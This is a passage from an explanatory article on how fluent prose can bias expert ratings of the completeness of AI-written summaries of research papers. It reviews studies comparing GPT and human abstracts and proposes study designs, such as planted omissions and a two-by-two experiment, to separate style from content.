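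The raters picked GPT-3.5's abstract as the most readable in 62% of cases, the authors' own in 31% and GPT-4's in 7%. On the 18-item checklist, however, the authors' abstracts scored highest, with an average of 11.9 items, compared with 7.9 for GPT-3.5's and 5.2 for GPT-4's. The table shows the share of abstracts that adequately reported some of the items.

| Item | Authors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
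| Objective | 69% | 90% | 60% |
| Conclusions | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Interventions | 85% | 58% | 31% |
| Result for the primary outcome | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Size and precision of the effect | 94% | 42% | 16% |
| Harms | 66% | 15% | 13% |
| Number of participants analysed | 52% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-3.5's abstracts did significantly worse than the authors' own on 10 of the 18 items and better on one, the objective. They usually stated a trial's objective and conclusion but left out much of the evidence in between. Invented content doesn't explain the gap, because the GPT-3.5 abstracts averaged only 0.03 hallucinated items each, or about two in the whole set.

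Omitting sample sizes, confidence intervals and side effects may be part of the reason AI summaries read so well, since these details slow a reader down. If so, a grader who lets readability influence a completeness score is rewarding the omissions. Hack and colleagues' results hint that adding detail can also make a text less readable. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained an average of 66 numbers, compared with 30 in the authors' abstracts, and the urologists rated them lower for being "clearly written and good quality" (3.21 against 3.52 out of 5). The dense figures are only one possible explanation, and the question combined clarity with quality, so the ratings don't show which of the two suffered.

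Hwang and colleagues' results show that graders can prefer a text's prose and still mark it down when they have to check one item at a time. The two judgments sometimes agreed, as with GPT-4's abstracts, which came last on both, partly because four of them described an unrelated study. The results don't demonstrate a halo effect, because the graders gave no overall rating of completeness that could have been too high.

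### What happens when experts disagree about quality

Another weakness of holistic ratings is that experts may disagree on them. The ten articles in Parkington and colleagues' study were about virtual-reality exercise games as a treatment for depression. In October 2025, three modes of GPT-5 summarised them, with instructions to write 250 to 500 words. The four raters scored those summaries and the researchers' own from 0 to 10 for overall quality and accuracy, but did not rate completeness separately.

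| Writer | Average length in words | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Deep Research mode | 313 | 8.06 |
| Human researchers | 306 | 7.97 |
| GPT-5, Agent mode | 137 | 7.58 |
| GPT-5, Auto mode | 91 | 6.95 |

To measure how far the raters agreed, Parkington and colleagues used the *intraclass correlation*. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the summaries, as opposed to disagreement between the raters. For the average of *k* raters, it is roughly

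intraclass correlation = *V* ÷ (*V* + *D*/*k*)

where *V* is the variance between the summaries and *D* is the variance due to disagreement. A value of 1 means that the raters' average reflects only differences between summaries, and a value near 0 means that it is almost all noise. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.5 as poor.

The four raters' average had an intraclass correlation of 0.06. With *k* = 4, this means that *D* was about 63 times as large as *V*. At that ratio, it would take nearly 190 raters to reach a respectable 0.75. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.47 to 0.43 (estimates from small samples can fall below zero), but even at its upper end four raters would be too few and 16 would be needed.

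A value this low makes the rating of any single summary almost meaningless. If the four raters gave one summary an average of 8 and another 7, there would be little reason to think the first was better. The group averages in the table are more reliable because each combines between 32 and 76 ratings, so random disagreements partly cancel out. The one-point gap between the human researchers and Auto mode was statistically significant. A gap of that size should by itself have raised the intraclass correlation to around 0.3, which is within the confidence interval, so agreement was probably poor but not quite as poor as 0.06 suggests.

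The difference of 0.09 between Deep Research and the human researchers could easily be noise, and the ratings were so inconsistent that the study could have missed a real difference of moderate size. The average for Deep Research also covers only the eight summaries it produced, so its failure to write the other two did not lower that average.

Careful raters can still agree poorly. If most of the summaries were about equally good, *V* would be small and even minor differences of taste would outweigh it. The raters may also have given completeness different weights, since "overall quality" lets each of them decide how much it counts. Hack and colleagues found similarly low agreement among eight reviewers, with values of 0.25 for quality and 0.057 for credibility.

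If all four raters had given well-written summaries an extra point, they would have agreed more and the intraclass correlation would have been higher, so their disagreement isn't evidence of a halo effect. A high correlation wouldn't prove that raters judged the content either, and averaging their scores can't remove a bias they share.

### Longer texts

In the table above, the four groups rank in the same order by quality rating as by length. With only four groups, this could be a coincidence. But length complicates most comparisons of this kind, because a longer text has room for more key points and also looks more thorough.

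OpenScholar answers research questions by drawing on 45 million scientific papers. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), a study in *Nature* had experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compare its literature reviews with ones by PhD students. The experts preferred one version of the system in 51% of cases and another in 70%. The two versions' reviews averaged 706 and 1,447 words, and the PhD students' reviews averaged 424. The experts preferred ChatGPT's reviews, which suffered from thin coverage, in only 31% of comparisons.

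The *Nature* researchers attribute the preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of information. That is plausible, and the added information helps a reader who wants a thorough review. But a preference rate alone can't separate the effect of the extra information from the impression that a long answer makes. It also doesn't show who is better at choosing what to include when space is short, which is the main difficulty in summarising a paper. OpenScholar's reviews also drew on many papers, so the result is only loosely relevant to summaries of one.

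### Persuasive abstracts with false claims

Good prose may persuade experts of false claims when they can't see the source. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test of this published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts generated by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the abstract in 31 of 40 readings of accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 readings of false ones.

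Yesil concludes that polished writing tricked the doctors. The experiment can't establish that, because it included no badly written abstracts for comparison. Grammar scores were nearly the same for the false abstracts (3.43) and the accurate ones (3.40). Whether a doctor would act on an abstract was related to its ratings for structure, accuracy and precision, but not to its rating for grammar. Good structure may have made the claims more convincing, or doctors who believed a claim may have rated everything about the abstract more highly, which would be a halo effect in the opposite direction.

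The results suggest that expertise does little to protect readers from being misled when they have nothing to check a text against. The same should apply to omissions, perhaps more strongly.

### Experts who keep the qualities apart

There is also evidence that experts can rate the content of a text poorly without thinking less of the writing. In *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, four emergency specialists rated ChatGPT's answers about 17 cases. The five answers with critical errors scored 4.15 for scientific adequacy, against 6.31 for the others. For ease of understanding, the scores were 6.05 and 6.47, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's text gives somewhat different averages from its table, but the pattern is the same. Clear prose evidently didn't stop these specialists from marking down answers with critical errors. But a critical error is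 much easier to notice than an omission, and with only five answers containing critical errors, the study could have missed a modest effect on either score.

Less specialised readers can also separate the qualities. Liu and colleagues' raters favoured human summaries for informativeness but not for coherence. When Akpinar and colleagues analysed which of their 18 survey questions people tended to answer alike, the questions about clarity and those about comprehensiveness formed separate groups. Neither result would have occurred if a halo effect had made every score match the rater's first impression. A weaker halo effect, of perhaps half a point on a 5-point scale, could still be present in both studies and would be large enough to reverse many of the comparisons between human and AI summaries.

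### Whether a fluent summary really conveys more

A completeness rating measures how fully a summary conveys the paper, and a reader who gets lost in a dense paragraph may miss the kidney injuries even if the summary mentions them. On this view, fluency is not only a source of error, and a grader is right to give the clearer of two equally detailed summaries a higher score. Both summaries would have the same coverage, which is one reason to report coverage separately.

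A blinded trial of summaries for the public partly tests whether fluent writing makes a summary seem more informative. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had GPT-4o write a plain-language summary from the abstract of each of the 18 most recent suitable Cochrane reviews. Two of the researchers, who belong to a Cochrane editorial group, and eleven laypeople rated these and the published summaries from 1 to 10. The two researchers also checked every summary against ten items based on Cochrane's guidance. If GPT-4o's summaries had seemed more informative only because they read better, they should have had no advantage on the items about content.

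| | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating for readability | 10 | 8 |
| Median rating for information | 9 | 8 |
| Median rating for level of detail | 9 | 8 |
| Sufficiently summarises the results | 94% | 61% |
| Sufficiently describes the limitations of the evidence | 64% | 36% |
| Briefly explains the methods | 97% | 92% |
| Uses everyday language without jargon | 75% | 61% |

GPT-4o's lead was largest on the results and the limitations, and its lead on everyday language was not statistically significant. This suggests that the higher ratings for information reflected real differences in content. The blinding also seems to have held unusually well, because the assessors recognised only 20% of GPT-4o's summaries and wrongly attributed 57% of them to people.

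The checklist is not fully independent of the impression, though, because the same two people judged whether a summary "sufficiently" described the results and rated its readability. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the researchers based its instructions and the checklist on the same guidance, which the human authors may not have followed closely. Because GPT-4o saw only the abstracts, the trial can't show whether it would have picked out a serious harm from a full paper.

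The laypeople's ratings are harder to interpret. They were asked how well the summary informed them, and a clear text could raise their scores either by informing them better or by only making them more confident that they were informed.

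## Study designs that separate fluency from completeness

A completeness rating may reflect a summary's writing as well as its content. To find out how much the writing matters, researchers can give graders a narrower task or use texts that differ only in prose or only in content. These designs vary widely in cost, and the most informative ones combine several controls.

### Separate scores for prose and content

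The easiest step is to have raters score fluency and completeness separately, as in BioASQ, a yearly competition for systems that answer biomedical questions. In its 2025 *Task 13b*, experts scored short answers out of 5 for several qualities, including readability and recall (how much of the necessary information an answer contains). The table shows four of the entries in two batches of questions.

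| Entry | Readability, batch 1 | Recall, batch 1 | Readability, batch 2 | Recall, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4O | 4.53 | 3.86 | 4.41 | 3.68 |
| Only uses GPT-4o | 4.52 | 3.84 | 4.56 | 3.60 |
| NN_Persona_2 | 4.13 | 4.38 | 4.19 | 4.21 |
| bioinfo-2 | 4.36 | 4.39 | 4.49 | 4.48 |

GPT4O tied for the highest readability score in the first batch, but 30 other entries had better recall. Its two scores average 4.2 and NN_Persona_2's average 4.3, so a single overall mark would have hidden the difference between the two entries.

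Across 50 entries in that batch, readability and recall correlated at 0.65. This may be a halo effect, or better systems may do better at both. Five more entries averaged below 1 on both scores, presumably because they answered only some of the questions. Including them raises the correlation to 0.97, so anyone looking for a halo effect in such data should remove incomplete entries first.

Separate scores help only if their definitions don't overlap. In the rating guidelines of *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), completeness counts towards both "informativeness" and "faithfulness". Omitting a harm from a summary would therefore lower both scores, so the two would be correlated even without a halo effect. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which concerns summaries of patient records, has separate items for clarity and succinctness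 and describes what each score means. This leaves graders less room to rely on a general impression, but they still read the prose before they score the content.

### Grading one key point at a time

Itemised grading reduces the influence of fluency. A grader asked whether the summary reports kidney injury in 5% of patients can't answer yes just because the text reads well. The experts who list the points to check must finish before they see any summary, or they may favour points that the summaries contain.

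The best evidence for grading in small units concerns faithfulness. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) collected two sets of grades for 120 summaries of biomedical papers and science fiction stories. In one set, three people rated each summary as a whole. In the other, three people judged whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between graders averaged 14.0 for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses.

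For biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. When the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases, the drop was smaller, from 11.7 to 9.3, so the benefit may be smaller for today's models, which reword more.

Part of the improvement comes from the rating scale. Graders of the biomedical summaries used a 5-point scale, where a one-step disagreement is worth at least 20 points out of 100, while an average of many yes-or-no answers moves in smaller steps. But graders rated whole summaries of the stories from 1 to 100, and the standard deviation fell even more for those, from 18.5 to 6.8. Closer agreement doesn't prove that fluency had less influence, since graders can share a bias.

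Itemised grading is slow. In a test on the stories, graders took a median of 41 seconds per clause, and nearly two minutes for each of the first five. Software that highlighted relevant passages did not make them more accurate, and most of the graders who were asked said they needed to read the whole source. Grading a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order, but it increased the spread between graders by 30% to 40%. Grading only half is riskier for key points, because the ungraded half may include the kidney injuries.

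Fluency can still affect itemised grades when it is unclear whether a summary matches an item. If a summary mentions "some effects on the kidneys", a grader who likes the text may count this as a match. A written rule for partial matches and a second grader reduce this risk.

### Matching the length

Giving all summaries the same word limit removes the advantages of longer texts. This takes almost no effort, although trimming existing summaries to fit can remove content.

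In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) tested how length affects automatic scores. They had a model expand or condense summaries of scientific papers while preserving their content, so a score that measured only content should have stayed about the same. Instead, most of the AI judges' scores rose or fell consistently with length. The study measured this with correlations, which reflect how consistently the scores changed, so even small changes could produce a high value. Researchers could show experts the same pairs of texts to see whether length affects their judgments too.

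Summaries of the same length can hold different amounts of information. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries had more complex sentences and more modifiers per noun than AI summaries. They suggest that simpler sentences may make the AI summaries feel more fluent but hold less information. If so, an easy style uses words that could have gone to facts. Asking each writer for summaries of 150, 300 and 600 words would show whether a gap in coverage closes as the word limit rises.

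### Rewriting every summary in one style

Researchers can also remove differences in style by having a language model rewrite every text. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used this method to compare research proposals by people and by AI. In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the rewriting also made the blinding more secure.

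The researchers warn that the rewriting may change the content. This is a serious problem for a study of omissions, because the model may drop the qualifiers being counted. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which also concerns research ideas, offers a way to check. Two annotators compared 320 originals with their rewritten versions to see whether details such as the research question, variables and methods had survived.

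A general rating is too blunt to show whether rewriting a summary has changed a key point. Guo, August and colleagues (2023), in *APPLS*, asked two people with doctorates in biology to compare 100 summaries with simplified versions by GPT-4. In 95% of the ratings, the simplified version was neutral or better for informativeness. This is reassuring about the rewrites overall, but a rater could easily give a neutral mark to a version that had lost one number. It is safer to check every key point before and after the rewrite and repair any that have changed.

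Even a perfect rewrite leaves some confounding, because it puts all the summaries in the rewriting model's style, which may suit AI summaries better than human ones. Summaries with more numbers will also still be harder to read.

*Know Your Audience* (2024) varied the complexity of AI-written summaries for the public in two studies, one that left their information content unrestricted and one that restricted it. If readers' preferences change when the content is held steady, content explains part of their preferences in the unrestricted study.

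### Asking readers questions about the paper

Researchers can test what people learn from a summary instead of asking whether it seems complete. If a summary omits the kidney injuries reported in an article, its readers can't learn from it how many patients had one, however well it is written. Clear writing may still raise scores by helping people find and understand the answers, but that is a real benefit to readers.

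Readers' ratings of a summary can differ from how well they understand it when tested. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025) had about 150 people read medical summaries written for the public. Participants rated the AI and human summaries about equally but understood the human ones better.

Questions can reveal what a summary omits only if they come from the article. In *ReLay* (2026), GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each abstract, answerable from the plain-language summary alone, and three medical annotators chose four of them. This is a sensible way to test whether people understand a summary, but it can't show what the summary leaves out. Software that generates questions from the shortened text has the same weakness. *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) warns that a very short text may score well because it yields only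 a few questions.

*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) tests for omissions with questions based on the original text. GPT-4 simplified the abstracts of 104 randomised trials. Annotators trained in linguistics then compared each version with the original and wrote questions that the original answered but the simplified text did not, or answered only vaguely. In one case, the original reported better function of the main artery in the arm, and GPT-4 changed this to better "arm function". An annotator asked how the researchers had measured the benefit.

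The annotators wrote 1,000 questions, about 42% of them on the methods and only 3.5% on the conclusions. They spent a median of 22 minutes on each abstract, so a full paper would take hours. Two annotators working on the same abstract agreed only moderately about which sentences had lost information (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50). GPT-4 was a poor substitute, since its questions fully matched only 28% of the annotators' questions. Newer models may do better, but experts should still write or check the questions.

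Another problem is that specialist readers can guess many answers from experience. A study therefore needs a group that answers the questions without a summary, and everyone needs the option to respond that the answer isn't in the summary.

### Planting omissions

A *planted omission* is a key point that researchers remove from a summary. They know what is missing, so they can count how many graders notice. They also need complete summaries to count false alarms, as the tests of AI judges on doctors' notes showed.

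*APPLS* is an early example of the method for biomedical text, though it tested automatic scores instead of people. Guo and colleagues started with summaries based on 6,311 abstracts. They deleted sentences until only one remained, and in separate versions they shuffled the sentences, altered numbers or simplified the wording. Each change was meant to affect mainly one quality. Deleting sentences lowered ROUGE and BERTScore, but so did simplifying the wording, so a drop in these scores did not show which change had caused it. None of the eight established automatic scores detected the altered numbers.

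Deleting a sentence from a summary also shortens it and may leave behind a "however" with nothing to contrast with. An editor can fix the transitions and replace the deleted sentence with a true but unimportant detail from the article. People who have not read the article can then rate the prose of both versions. If they find one smoother, the editor needs to revise further.

Another weakness is that real summaries often make information vague instead of deleting it. In the *InfoLossQA* data, Trienes and colleagues classified only 26% of the lost information as deleted and the other 74% as made vague. A planted test should therefore include some summaries that say only that the drug "affected kidney function in some patients". Graders may find such a sentence harder to fault than a complete omission.

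### A two-by-two experiment

Planted omissions are most informative when researchers vary the prose as well. Suppose a summary of the heart-failure trial contains 12 key points. An editor makes a second version without three of them, including the kidney injuries, and keeps the length the same. The editor then rewrites both versions in plain, choppy sentences without changing their content. Different experts, who have all read the article, rate the four versions for completeness out of 10. These are invented results:

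| | All 12 points | Three points removed | Cost of removing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished prose | 8.5 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Plain prose | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Cost of removing polish | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

Removing a quarter of the key points lowers the "completeness" rating by 0.6, while removing the polish lowers it by 1.1, so the rating depends more on style than on content. The polished summary that omits the kidney injuries scores higher (7.9) than the plain summary that includes them (7.4).

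The comparison between style and content depends on how much the editor changes. Here each missing key point lowers the score by an average of 0.2, so the polish offsets the loss of five or six key points. If the editor had removed nine key points instead of three, content would probably have mattered more than style.

In this example, polish raises scores but doesn't hide omissions, because removing points from the summary lowers its score by 0.6 in both styles. If the polished, incomplete version had scored 8.3 instead, removing points would lower the score by only 0.2 in polished prose but still by 0.6 in plain prose. This difference, which statisticians call an *interaction*, would suggest that good writing makes omissions harder to notice. Comparing only summaries in the same style would remove a constant bonus for polish, but it would not help graders notice omissions in polished prose.

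Researchers can test whether people take in more from polished text by giving the four versions to new readers and asking them questions about the paper. If readers of the polished versions answer no more questions correctly, the extra 1.1 points are hard to defend as a measure of what the summary conveys.

### A protocol for full-length papers

A feasible study could use 40 trial reports from one specialty and 16 graders with doctorates in the field. The trials should be newer than the models' training data. The models and the graders should receive the same files, with all tables and supplements.

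Before anyone writes a summary, three specialists who will not serve as graders read each paper and independently list its key points. A point stays on the list if at least two of them chose it. They discuss the points that only one of them chose and keep any that could change a reader's decision. If they can't agree, a fourth specialist decides. The original three also set the weights and the rule for partial matches at this stage. At two hours per specialist per paper, the lists take 240 hours.

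An editor then prepares the four versions of each paper's summary, all about 300 words long, and two people check them against the list. Each grader reads 20 papers and only one version of each paper's summary, with five summaries of each type in random order. This produces 320 ratings, 80 for each type. If reading and grading take an hour per paper, the graders need 320 hours in total.

Graders first give the holistic rating and then write down anything important that is missing. They see the list and mark each point only after these two steps, because the list would tell them what to look for. At the end, they guess whether a person or an AI wrote each summary.

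The analysis has to allow for strict graders and for papers that are hard to summarise. A *mixed-effects model* does this:

rating = *a* + *b*₁ × removed + *b*₂ × plain + *b*₃ × removed × plain + grader + paper + error

"Removed" is 1 if the summary lacks the three points and 0 otherwise, and "plain" is 1 if the prose is plain and 0 otherwise. In the first example, *a* is 8.5, *b*₁ is −0.6, *b*₂ is −1.1 and *b*₃, the interaction, is 0. The grader term is higher for lenient graders, and the paper term is higher for papers whose summaries all score well. The model should also let the effects of content and style vary by grader and by paper, because some people may care more about prose than others. Treating all 320 ratings as independent would make the results look too certain.

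If ratings vary by about 1.5 points, as they did in the headache specialists' study, this design would detect an average effect of about 0.5 points four times out of five. It would detect an interaction equally often only if the interaction were about 0.9 points, because detecting an interaction takes four times as many ratings as detecting an average effect of the same size. The graders' notes on missing content therefore matter because they show directly whether people overlook more omissions in polished text.

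Once the lists exist, comparing real summaries takes little extra work. An expert and an AI each write 300 words about every paper, and two new graders independently mark the key points in all 80 texts. A third grader settles their disagreements. At ten minutes a text, the first two graders need about 27 hours in total.

The researchers should preregister their analysis plan and publish the summaries, the prompts, the exact model versions, the graders' instructions, every specialist's original list and every individual mark. Few studies have done this. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. Only 2 had released the raw judgements, and only 12 included any statistical analysis. When Krishna and colleagues asked for data on biomedical summaries, some researchers replied that they had lost access to it or could not share it for compliance reasons.

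### Telling readers what a summary has removed

Even a careful experiment doesn't help someone reading a new AI summary who has no list of key points. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (*eLife*, 2026), Spitale and Germani propose that AI literature tools report how much information they have removed and how easily a reader can recover it.

They argue that shortening a text helps only up to a point. They define the value of a summary of length *L* as

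*V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) × *U*(*L*) ÷ *C*(*L*)

where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *U* is how usable the text is and *C* is the attention it takes to read. Usability stays near 1 until the summary becomes too short to include the conditions under which its claims are true, and then it collapses. That length depends on the reader's purpose. A summary that omits the age restriction in the heart-failure trial may be good enough for deciding whether to read the paper, but not for deciding whether to treat an 80-year-old. The formula illustrates the argument and does not come from measurements.

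Spitale and Germani worry most about reuse. Someone may save a summary made for screening papers and later rely on it in a clinical guideline. Grading each summary once against its source would miss this problem, because the summary was adequate for its first purpose. They call this a prediction, since nobody has yet followed an AI summary from its original use to a later document.

They propose three measures. "Coverage" is the share of a summary's claims that link to a source, not the share of the paper's key points that the summary includes. "Depth" is the effort needed to get from a claim to the passage behind it, and "warrant" is whether that passage supports the claim. A link can work even if the source doesn't support the claim. In a study they cite of 14 models that search the literature and write reports, over 94% of links worked, but the share of citations that supported the sentence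 ranged from 39% to 77%.

These measures would make claims easier to check, but none of them shows how much a tool has left out. Every sentence in the misleading heart-failure summary could link to the right passage, and the summary would score perfectly on all three measures despite omitting the kidney injuries. A tool could add a short notice that the summary uses nothing from the adverse-events table. Researchers could test such notices by deliberately leaving the injuries out of a summary and checking whether readers who see the notice open the table and find them.
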